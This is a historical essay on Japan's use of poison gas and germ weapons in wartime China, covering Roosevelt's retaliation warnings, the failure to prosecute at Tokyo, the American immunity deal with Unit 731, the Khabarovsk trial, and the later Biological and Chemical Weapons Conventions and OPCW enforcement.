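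In March 1943 Roosevelt said that he was checking new reports of gas from Chongqing, according to a news item of the time, *Poison gas (4-24-43)* (1943). His second formal warning followed on 8 June 1943. Later accounts give various dates for it, but The American Presidency Project's *Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a listing of his official papers, has 8 June, and so does the dispatch in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*. (A newspaper in Utah Digital Newspapers called it the third warning in twelve months, presumably because it counted the remark in March.)

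This time Roosevelt addressed all the Axis powers. He promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for gas used against any of the Allies, and named "munition centres, seaports, and other military objectives" as the targets. The threat was more specific than the first, but it had less to do with China. Roosevelt cited growing evidence that the Axis was preparing to use gas, although Japan had been using it for almost six years and he had spoken of Japan's use the year before.

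### Did the threat protect China?

In June 1942 the United States could not have carried out the threat on any serious scale. It had too little gas in the Pacific, as Grunden notes, and no air bases from which to bomb Japan regularly. Supplying gas to forces in China would have been even harder, because Japan held the coast and had just cut the road through Burma.

American readiness improved more slowly than Roosevelt's words suggested. The day after the second warning, the Chemical Warfare Service announced that it was prepared to match the enemy. But commanders in the Pacific did not want to give up scarce shipping space for gas they might never use. SIPRI, relying here mainly on a study by F. J. Brown, reports that even in mid-1945 the readily available stocks in the Pacific would have contaminated only about eleven square kilometres.

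From mid-1944 the Americans had a plan to retaliate if Japan used gas against their troops in the field. Bombers would attack Japan with gas, heavily at first and then with a quarter of their total bomb load. Roosevelt had promised to respond the same way if Japan used gas against the Chinese, but the plan covered only gas attacks on Americans.

Grunden, in his chapter in Friedrich and colleagues, reports that gas attacks in China increased through 1943, despite the first warning, and then declined. They were still occurring in June 1944, when Japanese troops used a blister agent near Hengyang, in Hunan province, and two American officers inspected the casualties. Washington therefore had evidence from its own men that Japan had done what Roosevelt had twice threatened to punish, but it did not retaliate.

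Tojo and Major General Akiyama told the Americans who questioned them that Roosevelt's threat had some effect, but both men were talking about the use of gas against Americans. The Japanese army had forbidden that six months before Roosevelt's first statement, so his warnings at most reinforced a decision Japan's leaders had already made.

Other Japanese officers took the threat less seriously. One senior officer told interrogators that "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare", and several others expressed the same view. SIPRI thinks they probably concluded this because the United States had not responded to the use of gas in China, even after the warning of June 1943. If so, the unfulfilled promise to China also made the American threat to retaliate for gas attacks on American soldiers less convincing. SIPRI also finds that Japanese opinion swung between this complacency and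 great fear, so both groups of officers may have been telling the truth.

The decline after 1943 is the best evidence that American power eventually gave China some protection. During 1944 American bombers came within reach of Japan, whose civilians had little protection against gas, and the Japanese government stopped making it. That must have limited how much gas the army could use in China in the long run, but the effect would have been slow because, according to SIPRI, most of the existing stocks were already there. The army also continued to use gas at Hengyang while it was recalling gas munitions from its troops in the Pacific. It evidently still thought the risk was much smaller in China.

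The warnings seem to have done little to protect China, since Japanese gas attacks there increased over the next eighteen months. Japan might have used even more gas without them, but that possibility alone is not enough evidence that they worked.

### Gas in Asia, gas in Europe

The United States lacked the gas to retaliate for China in 1942. The shortage lasted three more years, even though the country had a large chemical industry. In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon looks to the alliance for an explanation. He disputes the usual view that American policy was simply to retaliate automatically if the Axis used gas against the Allies. He argues that the government's actions sometimes conflicted with its declarations, and that its policy reflected the nature of the coalition.

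Between the wars, the Chemical Warfare Service and its supporters had helped stop the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol, and Moon writes that American officers could assume their country would decide for itself whether to use gas in a future war. The alliance with Britain took away much of that independence. If the United States gassed Japanese troops or cities, even in response to Japanese attacks, Germany would have a justification for using gas against Allied armies and civilians in Europe.

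This was a strong argument from the British point of view. Gas attacks in China were terrible but distant, and a gas war in Europe might have killed far more people, many of them civilians. But China was also a member of the coalition, and this reasoning left it without the protection Roosevelt had promised. His statement committed the United States to treat all its allies alike, but in practice the danger to the allies with the most to lose from a wider gas war outweighed the gas attacks already happening in China.

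The danger to Europe could explain why the United States held back during the years when gas attacks in China were at their worst. It can't be the whole explanation, because the danger ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the United States still held back. It may also help explain the shortage, since commanders had little reason to fill ships with a weapon they did not expect permission to use.

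### Proposals to use gas first

Some Americans wanted to go beyond retaliation. General Porter's proposal after Tarawa was meant to win the remaining islands with fewer American casualties, and he did not argue that it would protect the Chinese.

The idea came up again in the summer of 1945, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November. They expected the Japanese to be more willing to use gas there than in earlier battles, and wanted enough gas in the Pacific to respond. Planners calculated that this would take about 48 shiploads. By mid-July they estimated that the first month of a gas war would require 1,139,000 bombs, of which only 248,000 were in the area.

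After such a large effort, some officers asked why the United States should wait for Japan to use gas first. Gas seemed the most efficient way to clear defended caves. An American committee on chemical warfare had calculated that unrestricted use would force Japan to surrender within three months, though the War Department's operations staff doubted that gas would be so decisive. Roosevelt, who had made the 1943 declaration, had died, Germany could no longer retaliate, and American public opinion seemed to be shifting in favour of using gas.

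Another consideration SIPRI lists is that Japan had already given the United States a justification by using gas itself. The United States could cite the attacks on China, along with the few on American troops, to answer anyone who accused it of breaking the ban first. But the purposes SIPRI describes were to save American lives and end the war sooner, so the attacks on China were a justification rather than a motive.

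The proposals did not get far. The Joint Chiefs ordered more gas in June but gave it no priority for shipping. General Marshall, the army chief of staff, felt that sending it to the Pacific would amount to a decision to use it. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed the idea as soon as he heard of it. Making more gas bombs would also have left fewer casings for incendiaries, which had already proved effective against Tokyo in March. The chiefs never seriously debated the question before President Truman left for the Potsdam conference in July, and nobody asked him to authorise gas. The first atomic bomb test, on 16 July, removed the argument that only gas could end the war quickly.

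In 1942 Roosevelt offered retaliation as protection for the Chinese, but by 1945 their exposure to Japanese gas had become one reason for the United States not to use its own. American intelligence overestimated Japan's remaining capacity for gas warfare, and planners believed that if the United States used gas first, Japan could inflict severe damage on civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, whom SIPRI describes as hostages.

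## Why was almost nobody prosecuted?

When the Tokyo tribunal opened its trial of 28 Japanese leaders in May 1946, Chinese prosecutors expected to charge Japan with using both gas and germ weapons. The accused included Tojo, Hata and Umezu. Umezu had commanded the Kwantung Army, which included Unit 731, from 1939 to 1944. The judges convicted all three men in November 1948, but not for gas or germ warfare. The American prosecutors had by then dropped both cases, for different reasons.

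### The gas evidence

The prosecutors worked in the International Prosecution Section, under the American lawyer Joseph Keenan. China's team was its lead prosecutor, Hsiang Che-chun, and one assistant, so Keenan lent Hsiang two Americans, Colonel Thomas Morrow and the civilian lawyer David Nelson Sutton. Morrow and Sutton spent a month in China from 12 March 1946 looking for documents and witnesses, with Morrow investigating gas and Sutton germ warfare.

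Morrow came back with enough evidence to go to court. The deputy director of the Chinese army's medical corps had himself diagnosed 30 or 40 soldiers at Yichang who had burns around the eyes, armpits and crotch. A gas defence officer who had taken photographs there could describe the same injuries. A Chinese brigadier general had found Japanese howitzer shells filled with hydrogen cyanide on a battlefield in 1943, and still had the notebook in which he had recorded the analysis. A museum near Chongqing held spent gas bombs and shells, and its director was willing to testify.

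On 13 May Morrow and a colleague, Kenneth Parkinson, sent a draft brief on Japan's aggression in China to Keenan and to General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the Allied occupation. The brief listed "the outlawed use of poison gas" alongside massacres as a feature of the war, and included Major Woo's count of 1,312 uses of gas.

The final version, dated 24 May, still gave the number of casualties and mentioned that Japan had made poison gas, but it left out the eyewitnesses, diaries, photographs, medical records and captured munitions. Morrow and Parkinson now wrote that the prosecution should not "over-emphasize" gas because Japanese troops had used it only in emergencies, and mostly in the form of tear, sneezing and vomiting gas. The claim about emergencies is hard to reconcile with 1,312 uses, and the description of the gases contradicted their own first draft, in which a doctor was ready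 to testify about blister burns.

They added that gas had caused only a small share of China's casualties, which China itself counted at more than 3.8 million. The arithmetic is right, since 26,968 gas casualties would be about 0.7 per cent of that total. But the rules prohibited gas regardless of how many people it injured.

Their last reason was that the accused might point to American conduct in reply. Tojo and Hata had pointed out that Americans used similar gases in labour disputes, and Tojo had asked about the atomic bomb. If the prosecution emphasised gas, defence lawyers could ask why burning soldiers at Yichang was a crime and destroying Hiroshima was not. An American prosecutor had good reason to dread that question, but the defence could ask it about any charge of killing civilians, and the prosecutors pursued those charges anyway.

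The new arguments came from Lieutenant Colonel Beebe's interviews with Tojo and Hata in April. Morrow learned of them in mid-May, between the two drafts, so the prosecution repeated what two of the accused had said in their own defence. Beebe belonged to the Chemical Warfare Service, which wanted to go on developing gas weapons, and a conviction in Tokyo would have made that harder. From then on, the Service's chief in Tokyo controlled which evidence about Japanese gas reached the prosecutors.

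The timing and the wording strongly suggest that the service had the evidence cut, because nothing else about the case had changed in eleven days. The case was probably winnable. Morrow's first draft cited Japanese documents and officers as evidence that Tokyo had permitted gas in emergencies. This evidence connected the high command to at least part of the gas war, and one of the accused, Hata, had commanded in China for years. The charge remained in an appendix to the indictment, without the evidence to support it.

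### Why Sutton found too little on germ warfare

Sutton interviewed Chinese public health doctors who had investigated the plague outbreaks, and several were ready to testify, according to *Faustian bargain for bio-war knowhow* (Zhao, 2022), an article in the state-run China Daily. One was W. I. Chen, who had performed an autopsy on a plague victim at Changde. But none of the doctors had seen the aircraft. Nobody had taken statements from survivors, and Sutton had no mandate to travel to the affected towns to take them. In late April he told Keenan that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the charge".

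This was a fair judgement of what Sutton had, but other Americans already had access to Ishii, who knew the most. The Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII* describes how Ishii staged his own funeral in a village outside Tokyo, with priests and mourners. American officers soon found him. By March 1946 Lieutenant Colonel Arvo Thompson was interviewing him at length. Thompson came from Camp Detrick in Maryland, the centre of America's germ warfare programme. Morrow asked to question Ishii that month, but the Americans in charge of him refused.

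Wang Xuan, a Chinese researcher who later led the plaintiffs in the Tokyo germ warfare lawsuit, told Zhao that if Sutton's evidence was too thin, the Chinese prosecutors should have had access to the chief suspects. She seems right. In May, Hsiang also left Sutton a translated statement by a deserter from Unit 1644, who described germ attacks in Zhejiang and Jiangxi in 1942. Sutton did not pursue it and concentrated on the Nanjing massacre, for which he had much better evidence.

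In June Keenan told his staff that G-2, MacArthur's military intelligence section, would run a central office for interrogations. G-2's head, General Charles Willoughby, wanted Ishii's knowledge for the American weapons programme. Prosecutors now had to go through him to question anyone.

The Soviet prosecutors reopened the matter in September 1946, with statements from Karasawa and Kawashima about the experiments on prisoners. Frank Tavenner replied for the Americans on 13 December that it would not be "wise or reasonable" to bring the two men to Tokyo (Tavenner 1946, *Bacteriological Warfare*). He explained that the judges would not hear evidence of atrocities unless the prosecution could connect it with one of the accused, and that an American investigator had spent seven weeks on the subject without finding that the General Staff in Tokyo had ordered the experiments.

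The judges' rule was a real obstacle, but the reply has two weaknesses. It focused on orders from Tokyo, although Umezu was a defendant and Unit 731 had reported directly to him. It also relied on an investigator who was presumably Thompson. Tsuchiya (2006), in *The Imperial Japanese Medical Atrocities and Its Enduring Legacy*, writes that Ishii's group hid the human experiments from Thompson, as they had from his predecessor. If Thompson was the investigator, Tavenner turned away two men who admitted to the experiments partly because Ishii had deceived Thompson.

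The Soviet side may not have pressed very hard either. Polunina (2014), in *Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, argues that Soviet prosecutors seemed reluctant to raise germ warfare in court. The Soviet government was also interested in the weapons and hoped to exchange information with the Americans.

### What the Americans promised

Lieutenant Colonel Murray Sanders, the first of the Camp Detrick investigators, reached Japan two days before MacArthur. Tsuchiya writes that in September 1945 Sanders asked MacArthur and Willoughby to promise Ishii and his researchers immunity from war crimes charges in exchange for their data. If the two generals agreed, their promise evidently didn't satisfy Ishii, who was still demanding a promise of immunity twenty months later.

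The journalist John Powell obtained many of the later papers under the Freedom of Information Act and published them in 1981. Feinstein (1999), in *Japanese Imperial Army Disclosure Act of 1999*, had his article reprinted in the Congressional Record. The papers show how a Soviet request for Ishii in January 1947 changed the bargaining. "We have stalled," an American staff officer wrote that March. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to hand Ishii over but would let the Soviets question him under American supervision. MacArthur's staff wanted experts from Washington to help, and in April Norbert Fell of Camp Detrick left for Tokyo.

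Fell could now confront the Japanese with the Soviet statements, and the prospect of a Soviet trial gave them a reason to cooperate. On 6 May MacArthur's headquarters cabled that three Japanese had described human experiments and that Ishii had tacitly confirmed them. Ishii offered to explain the whole programme if he received immunity "in documentary form for himself, superiors and subordinates".

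According to a memorandum of the same day, junior men would probably talk if the Americans assured them that their information would stay within intelligence channels and not be used as evidence in a war crimes trial, but senior men would need written immunity. The War Department was willing to give Ishii written immunity. The State Department objected to putting anything in writing that might later cause embarrassment, and thought an assurance of secrecy would be enough.

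The decision went to the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, which handled occupation policy for the three departments. Its working group on the Far East agreed that the Japanese should be told only that their information would remain in intelligence channels. The group noted in its paper that the "practical effect" was that the United States would not prosecute any of them for germ warfare. Tsuchiya quotes a paper of 1 August 1947 with the same conclusion, that the value of the data to national security far outweighed the value of a trial.

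None of these accounts includes a signed grant of immunity. The surviving papers contain Ishii's demand for one and an assurance of secrecy that amounted to much the same thing. Some of the Japanese believed they had a firm promise. Five former members told Yoshinaga Haruko, who made a television documentary about the unit in 1976, that the Americans had offered them complete protection. An army surgeon named Takahashi recalled writing reports in 1947 on condition that the Americans protect him from the Soviets. A written guarantee to Ishii may yet turn up in an archive, but whether or not one exists, the United States never charged any of the unit's germ warfare staff.

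The Americans also paid them. In 2005 the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi found two memoranda Willoughby wrote in July 1947, asking his superiors not to restrict the fund he used. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed 2006) quotes Willoughby's list of expenses, which included direct payments, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills. The total was no more than 150,000 to 200,000 yen. By December the investigator Edwin Hill put the cost at 250,000 yen, so the spending had probably continued. Reed converts Willoughby's sum to about 2,000 dollars at the 2006 exchange rate, though it was worth considerably more in occupied Japan. Ishii surely valued protection from a trial far more than his share of this money.

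### The argument for keeping quiet

Two American officials, Edward Wetter and H. I. Stubblefield, argued for the arrangement in a memorandum of 1 July 1947. The Japanese had the only known data from controlled experiments on how germ weapons affect people. American scientists had only animal experiments, which were a poor guide to human doses. The Soviet Union appeared to have only a small part of the Japanese material, and a public trial would reveal the rest to every government.

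This argument was stronger than it may now appear, but it did not rule out a trial. According to Tsuchiya, the Soviet Union had been studying germ weapons since 1928, and the United States only since 1942. American officials who feared a Soviet germ attack could reasonably want to know what dose of anthrax was dangerous, and want nobody else to learn it from a court transcript. They could not undo the experiments, and no American laboratory could decently repeat them. But prosecutors did not need infectious doses to prove that doctors had killed their prisoners. They could have left out the most dangerous evidence, or the judges could have heard it in private.

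By then the claim that there was too little evidence was becoming untenable. On 22 June the War Department had sent Tokyo a telegram, *WAR 80671* (1947), asking for everything known about Ishii's possible crimes. It described the evidence the legal section then held as insufficient for a trial. Alva Carpenter, MacArthur's chief legal officer, consulted Tavenner again. Tavenner now reported that Karasawa's statement confirmed that Ishii's unit had carried out the Ningbo raid, and that there was strong circumstantial evidence of attacks on Quzhou, Jinhua and Changde. On 27 June Carpenter told Washington that the information "warrants conclusion" that Ishii's group had violated the rules of land warfare, but added that he was not recommending charges.

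Cecil Hubbert, a member of the committee's working group, objected on 15 July that the United States was prosecuting German doctors at Nuremberg for fatal experiments on human beings, and that the court there had condemned such experiments as war crimes. He also warned that Soviet investigators might have discovered that American prisoners were among Ishii's victims. Hubbert nevertheless supported the arrangement. Carpenter had reported less than three weeks earlier that the evidence could sustain a charge, but Hubbert suggested that the final paper describe it as apparently too weak.

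Most of these objections were about what would happen if the arrangement became public. Carpenter came closest to saying that a crime had gone unpunished, and he immediately added that he was not making a recommendation. Bert Röling, the Dutch judge at Tokyo, read the papers in 1981 and wrote that the American authorities had worried only about a public outcry at home. He called it "a bitter experience" to learn that the American government had kept such crimes from his court.

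Hubbert's warning about American prisoners remains unproven. Powell believed that such experiments had happened, and cited a 1956 FBI memorandum in which a Defense Department official said so. The historian Sheldon Harris doubted it because no American held at the main camp in Mukden had reported any. Hubbert and his colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to write it down, but still recommended protecting the suspects.

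American courts could be severe with Japanese doctors in other cases. In May and June 1945, surgeons at Kyushu Imperial University killed eight captured American airmen in experimental operations. In August 1948, a military tribunal in Yokohama sentenced two army officers and three doctors to death and others, including a head nurse, to prison. The sentences were reduced in 1950, and nobody was executed. The victims were certainly American, which must have mattered, and the surgeons had no weapons data to offer.

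### How much was the data worth?

Willoughby told Washington that the data might "prove invaluable", and Hill reported in December 1947 that it had added greatly to American scientists' knowledge. Fell had supervised much of the reporting but was less impressed. He considered the human results "somewhat fragmentary" because no experiment had used enough people to give statistically valid conclusions (Tsuneishi 2006, *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*).

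Tsuneishi thinks Willoughby's office exaggerated the data because it was about to lose control of its secret fund. Hill's praise does not settle whether it did, because he was not entirely independent. He thanked Willoughby for his wholehearted cooperation, and both men called the cost "a mere pittance", which suggests Hill had seen Willoughby's argument and adopted some of it.

Some of the material may also have been less unusual than the Americans believed. They received three large autopsy reports, on anthrax, glanders and plague. Tsuneishi accepts that the first two describe experiments on prisoners, but argues that the plague report records an investigation of the 1940 outbreak in Manchuria. It gives its subjects' initials, ages and sexes, whereas the other two describe theirs almost as laboratory animals.

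Harris collected more than a thousand pages of American documents and concluded that the Japanese data were of "minor significance" at best, the Los Angeles Times reported. He thought the American programme was already well ahead. By 1945 the Americans were preparing to make a million small anthrax bombs, while Ishii had never produced a practical weapon of mass destruction. Powell saw some signs of Japanese influence, such as later American work on spreading disease with feathers, but said nobody knew how much the Japanese results had advanced the American programme.

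Harris is probably right, though he was judging with hindsight. The officials of 1947 might have hoped that the material would prove more useful as they studied it. But Fell, their own expert, had completed a summary of his findings on 20 June, before the committee papers that called the data vital, so a more sceptical assessment was available to them.

The United States also wanted to keep the data from Moscow, whatever their quality. It only partly succeeded. The Soviet Union already held Karasawa, Kawashima and other members of the unit, and Polunina cites later histories which found that the Soviet weapons programme had benefited from the Japanese experience.

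### The trial at Khabarovsk

From 1946 Soviet investigators searched for germ warfare staff among some 600,000 Japanese prisoners, and spoke to more than 10,000 of them. In October 1949 the Soviet government decided to hold a trial in Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. It lasted six days, from 25 to 30 December. Polunina gives the sentences, all of them in labour camps:

| Sentence | Defendants |
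|---|---|
| 25 years | Yamada, commander of the Kwantung Army; Kajitsuka, its medical chief; Takahashi, its veterinary chief; Kawashima of Unit 731 |
| 20 years | Karasawa of Unit 731; Sato, who had led the units in Guangzhou and Nanjing |
| 18 years | Nishi, a branch chief of Unit 731 |
| 15 years | Mitomo, a sergeant in Unit 100 |
| 12 years | Onoue, a branch chief of Unit 731 |
| 10 years | Hirazakura, a veterinary surgeon in Unit 100 |
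| 3 years | Kurushima, a laboratory orderly |
| 2 years | Kikuchi, a corporal |

None of them was still in a Soviet camp after 1956.

The trial was poor as a legal proceeding. The court applied a secret 1943 decree that covered Germans and their allies who had murdered Soviet civilians and prisoners of war. Japan was not on the decree's list of enemies. The officials who prepared the case knew this and told Stalin that the Japanese crimes were "analogous". Most of the victims were also Chinese, not Soviet. The prosecutors dealt with this partly by blurring the difference between Soviet citizens and Russians who lived in Manchuria, though one witness did testify that he had sent about 40 Soviet citizens to Unit 731. The defence lawyers accepted their clients' guilt and asked only for leniency, and one used his speech to praise Stalin.

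Polunina considers the sentences unusually light and suspects that they were given in exchange for information. If so, both powers gave up punishment to get data. Her best evidence is the timing. The Soviet government hurried to finish the trial before the end of 1949, and in January 1950 it restored the death penalty, which it had abolished in 1947. But four men received 25 years, the maximum the law then allowed, and the two shortest terms went to the most junior defendants. Officials may have wanted to keep the senior men alive for their knowledge, but the sentences alone don't prove it.

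Western governments and newspapers mostly ignored the trial or called it propaganda. No foreign reporters attended. William Sebald, MacArthur's diplomatic chief, suggested that the story might be fiction and said it was obviously a "smoke screen" to distract from the Japanese prisoners whom the Soviet Union had not accounted for. The missing prisoners were a genuine grievance. But MacArthur's headquarters had known for more than two years that the central allegations were true. It had confirmed in a memorandum of May 1947 that the Soviet interrogations were authentic, though Sebald may not have seen the memorandum.

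Others had more honest doubts. Röling read the published account at the time and did not believe it, because he could not imagine such crimes happening without his court hearing of them. He also distrusted the claim that the emperor had given secret orders, which sounded to him like an excuse to put the emperor on trial. After reading the American papers in 1981, he accepted that they confirmed the crimes described in the Khabarovsk judgment.

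Historians now generally accept the testimony's account of the experiments and the main attacks, which American and Japanese documents support, but remain cautious about statements made only by prisoners in Soviet hands. Polunina concludes that it would be short-sighted to dismiss Khabarovsk as merely a show trial. The trial had faults, but it was the only Allied one devoted to Japan's germ warfare. The People's Republic of China tried Japanese war criminals in 1956, but the defendants included only one surgeon from Ishii's network, and no defendant was sentenced to death.

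### What the archives have added

The United States released its files slowly. In November 1999 Senator Feinstein introduced a bill to open the government's remaining files on Japanese chemical and germ warfare experiments. She attached a letter from Harris, who alleged that officials were destroying sensitive documents. He had heard that staff disposed of papers at Dugway, an army proving ground in Utah, after he did research there. He also wrote that Detrick's retired information officer had told him of an order to "get rid of that stuff".

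A disclosure law followed in 2000, and an interagency working group began searching for records. Pacific Atrocities Education's *The Japanese Imperial Government Disclosure Act of 2000* notes that the group specifically asked agencies for any material on Ishii. The group announced its results in January 2007, in the National Archives' *100,000 Pages Declassified in Search for Japanese War Crimes Records*. Only a small portion of the newly opened pages concerned Japanese war crimes. The group also found that millions of relevant pages were already open, most of them since the 1970s, but researchers had looked at very few. It published a guide to 1,400 documents on Unit 731 and germ warfare.

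This makes it less likely that the American government is still hiding a large collection, but a search of surviving files cannot show whether Harris was right about the destroyed ones. The defence ministry papers that emerged in Tokyo in 2025 are about the experiments and contain nothing new about the bargain with the Americans.

More recent discoveries help explain why so few former members spoke. In July 2026 the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed a documentary based on more than 200 photographs that a second-hand bookseller in Shizuoka had found. Xing (2026) reports in *New NHK documentary shines light on Japanese Unit 731’s buried war horrors*, an article for the Chinese state outlet Global Times, that the producers identified 26 members of the unit in the pictures and visited their households. In 1945 Ishii had ordered his staff not to contact one another, mention the unit to outsiders,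 or list their wartime duties when they applied for jobs.

The Japanese government could find at least some of these men without their confessions, because the veterans of the Hailar branch had reported their wartime duties to its health ministry.

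## Did the unpunished use weaken the ban?

The Tokyo judges convicted nobody of gas or germ warfare, and scholars disagree about how much this damaged the ban. Jeanne Guillemin, in her chapter in Friedrich and colleagues, thinks the damage was serious. She argues that after the trial, states built up both kinds of weapon with few restraints until the end of the Cold War. When the nerve gas sarin killed Syrian civilians in 2013 and 2017, governments had no precedent to apply and were almost as unsure how to punish the offence as they had been in 1946.

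The other view is that the ban largely survived the war. The great powers almost never gassed one another, during the war or after it, and the law later became much stricter. The political scientist Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) is the best-known account of why the rule lasted. Price finds that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military shortcomings fully explain why people regard it as worse than shells or fire, which can kill just as cruelly. Part of his explanation is that governments adopted the 1899 declaration before any army relied on gas shells. Another part is that the delegates saw it as a rule among "civilised" states, and keeping it became one of the marks of being such a state.

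Gas therefore seemed less shocking when the victims lived outside that circle. Price reads Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia this way. Other governments did not conclude from them that gas would become normal in a war between European powers.

China doesn't fit this account neatly, since it had joined both the 1899 declaration and the Geneva Protocol and was formally among the states the ban protected. But the League's members did little more for China than they had done for Ethiopia. If Price's argument extends to China, the great powers' restraint survived Japan's breach partly because they had never expected the ban to protect the Chinese as it protected them. Guillemin's complaint about punishment would then also be correct, since the ban could hold firmly among strong states while doing very little to protect weaker ones.

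### What would a conviction have changed?

Guillemin's claim about the spread of the weapons is harder to defend. The Protocol banned only their use, so even if the judges had convicted Hata of gassing Chinese troops, the American and Soviet stockpiles would have remained lawful. The gases that mattered most after the war also came from Germany, not Japan. German chemists had invented sarin and the other early nerve agents, and the Allies took them in 1945.

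Japan contributed slightly more to the development of germ weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union both learned something from Unit 731's staff. But both countries already had programmes running, and their fear of each other gave them ample reason to continue.

The strongest support for Guillemin's view is that the US Chemical Warfare Service wanted evidence of Japan's gas use kept out of court. Its officers thought a precedent would matter, and they presumably understood the politics of their budget. A precedent might have made Congress slower to pay for new gases, though nobody can show that it would have stopped the arms race.

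Later users of chemical weapons mostly chose victims who could not retaliate with the same weapons, such as Yemeni villagers whom Egypt gassed in the 1960s, Kurdish villagers in Iraq in the 1980s, and Syrian civilians. Both views predict this pattern, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

### The Korean War allegations

In early 1952 North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping plague-infected fleas and other diseased insects on Korea and north-eastern China. That autumn a commission of foreign scientists accepted the charge and compared the alleged American methods with Japan's. Its best-known member, the British biochemist Joseph Needham, had spent part of the war in Chongqing and knew about the Japanese plague raids. The United States denied the charge and asked for a Red Cross investigation, which China and North Korea refused.

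The charge was very probably false. In 1998 the historians Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published Soviet documents from 1953. In some of them, Moscow told Mao Zedong that the accusations were fictitious. Others describe how Soviet advisers helped to prepare false evidence of infection. Historians could not inspect the originals, because a Japanese reporter had copied the documents by hand in a Russian archive. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman argued in a book published the same year that the allegations were true. But Wu Zhili, who had run the medical service of the Chinese forces in Korea and had no obvious reason to help the Americans, also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published after his death.

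American secrecy made the false charge easier to believe. China had suffered real attacks with plague fleas in 1940, and the United States had protected the men responsible and dismissed the Soviet trial that exposed them. American officials could not explain what they had obtained from Ishii, or what they had done with it, without admitting the bargain. So a Chinese doctor who found unusual insects in the snow in 1952 had better grounds for suspicion than those officials could acknowledge.

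The affair probably also did harm by giving Western readers who distrusted communist claims about Korea a reason to doubt the Khabarovsk testimony about Unit 731, most of which was true. The Protocol provided no inspectors to investigate either set of claims.

### What the later treaties changed

In 1969 President Nixon unexpectedly gave up offensive germ weapons. Three years later governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire such weapons. The Protocol had allowed all four, so under it Ishii's laboratories would have been lawful until he used what they produced.

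The 1972 convention did not create an inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The convention also promises help to a party in danger from germ weapons, but only if the Council decides that the danger exists. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a programme much larger than Ishii's. President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American secrets. Compliance still depends largely on trust and on what national intelligence services can discover.

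The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep chemical weapons, and they cannot attach reservations. The promise also applies in wars with non-members, so no country's entry into a war can cancel it, whereas American entry in 1941 arguably cancelled the 1899 declaration between Japan and China. Members may not retaliate with gas either. The convention also bans the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, which would have ruled out Tojo's argument that police forces used the same gases.

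The ban on retaliation in kind removed the only sanction the Protocol had relied on. It ended the advantage that countries with gas had over countries without it, but left every member dependent on inspectors and other governments.

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare their weapons and open relevant factories to inspection. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last of them to finish destroying its own, in July 2023, according to WUFT's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means* (2023).

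Inspectors have more trouble with weapons that a government does not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after the sarin attack near Damascus, but Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its programme. Arias said that more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme, and that 19 of the 26 problems his staff found in Syria's declarations were still unresolved. In August 2026, nearly two years after Assad fell, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

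Punishment depends even more on political will. Russia, Assad's ally, used its veto in 2017 to end a joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW into who had used gas in Syria. The OPCW's members then set up their own investigators, and in 2021 they took away Syria's voting rights, a first for any member, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The investigators also work slowly. They took more than nine years to publish their finding that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, and by then the government responsible no longer existed.

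They also have no standing authority outside Syria. The OPCW explains that its members must decide case by case whether to set up a system to identify perpetrators in another country. Its staff cannot act on their own initiative over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

Ukraine has received more help, partly because it asked for it. OPCW experts visited three times at its request, and their reports confirm that several battlefield samples contained CS, a common tear gas. The reports do not identify who used it, and each side accuses the other. *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) gives Ukraine's own count, which comes from a country at war and is much larger than anything the OPCW has confirmed. In *Statement*, Japan's ambassador, Michii (2026), regretted that Russia had given no credible answer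 to questions about its alleged use of such agents, and called for users of chemical weapons to be held accountable.

Wellington Koo asked the League for neutral observers in 1938 and did not get them, so even these visits are a considerable improvement. But reports of gas use have continued. The gas is an irritant, the kind of weapon whose status Japanese generals disputed in 1946, and an attacker may still expect other governments to react less strongly to it than to sarin.

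The convention also promises help, such as masks, detectors, medical supplies and training, to a member that suffers or faces a gas attack. Members decide how much to give. By March 2026 they had put 8.2 million euros into a special fund for Ukraine, and the OPCW had spent 3.4 million of it. Masks and training would have been very useful to the Chinese infantry of 1938, most of whom had neither. But the convention does not oblige any member to fight for another or to impose sanctions on an attacker.

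### The gas that Japan left behind

As the war ended, the Japanese army buried its remaining gas munitions in China or threw them into rivers. According to Deng and Evans, Tokyo feared that Soviet troops would find them and expose conduct inconsistent with the Geneva Protocol. On 12 August 1945, men of Unit 516, the Kwantung Army's chemical warfare unit, dropped drums of gas from a railway bridge into the Nen River. Another unit buried more than 200 drums in two pits.

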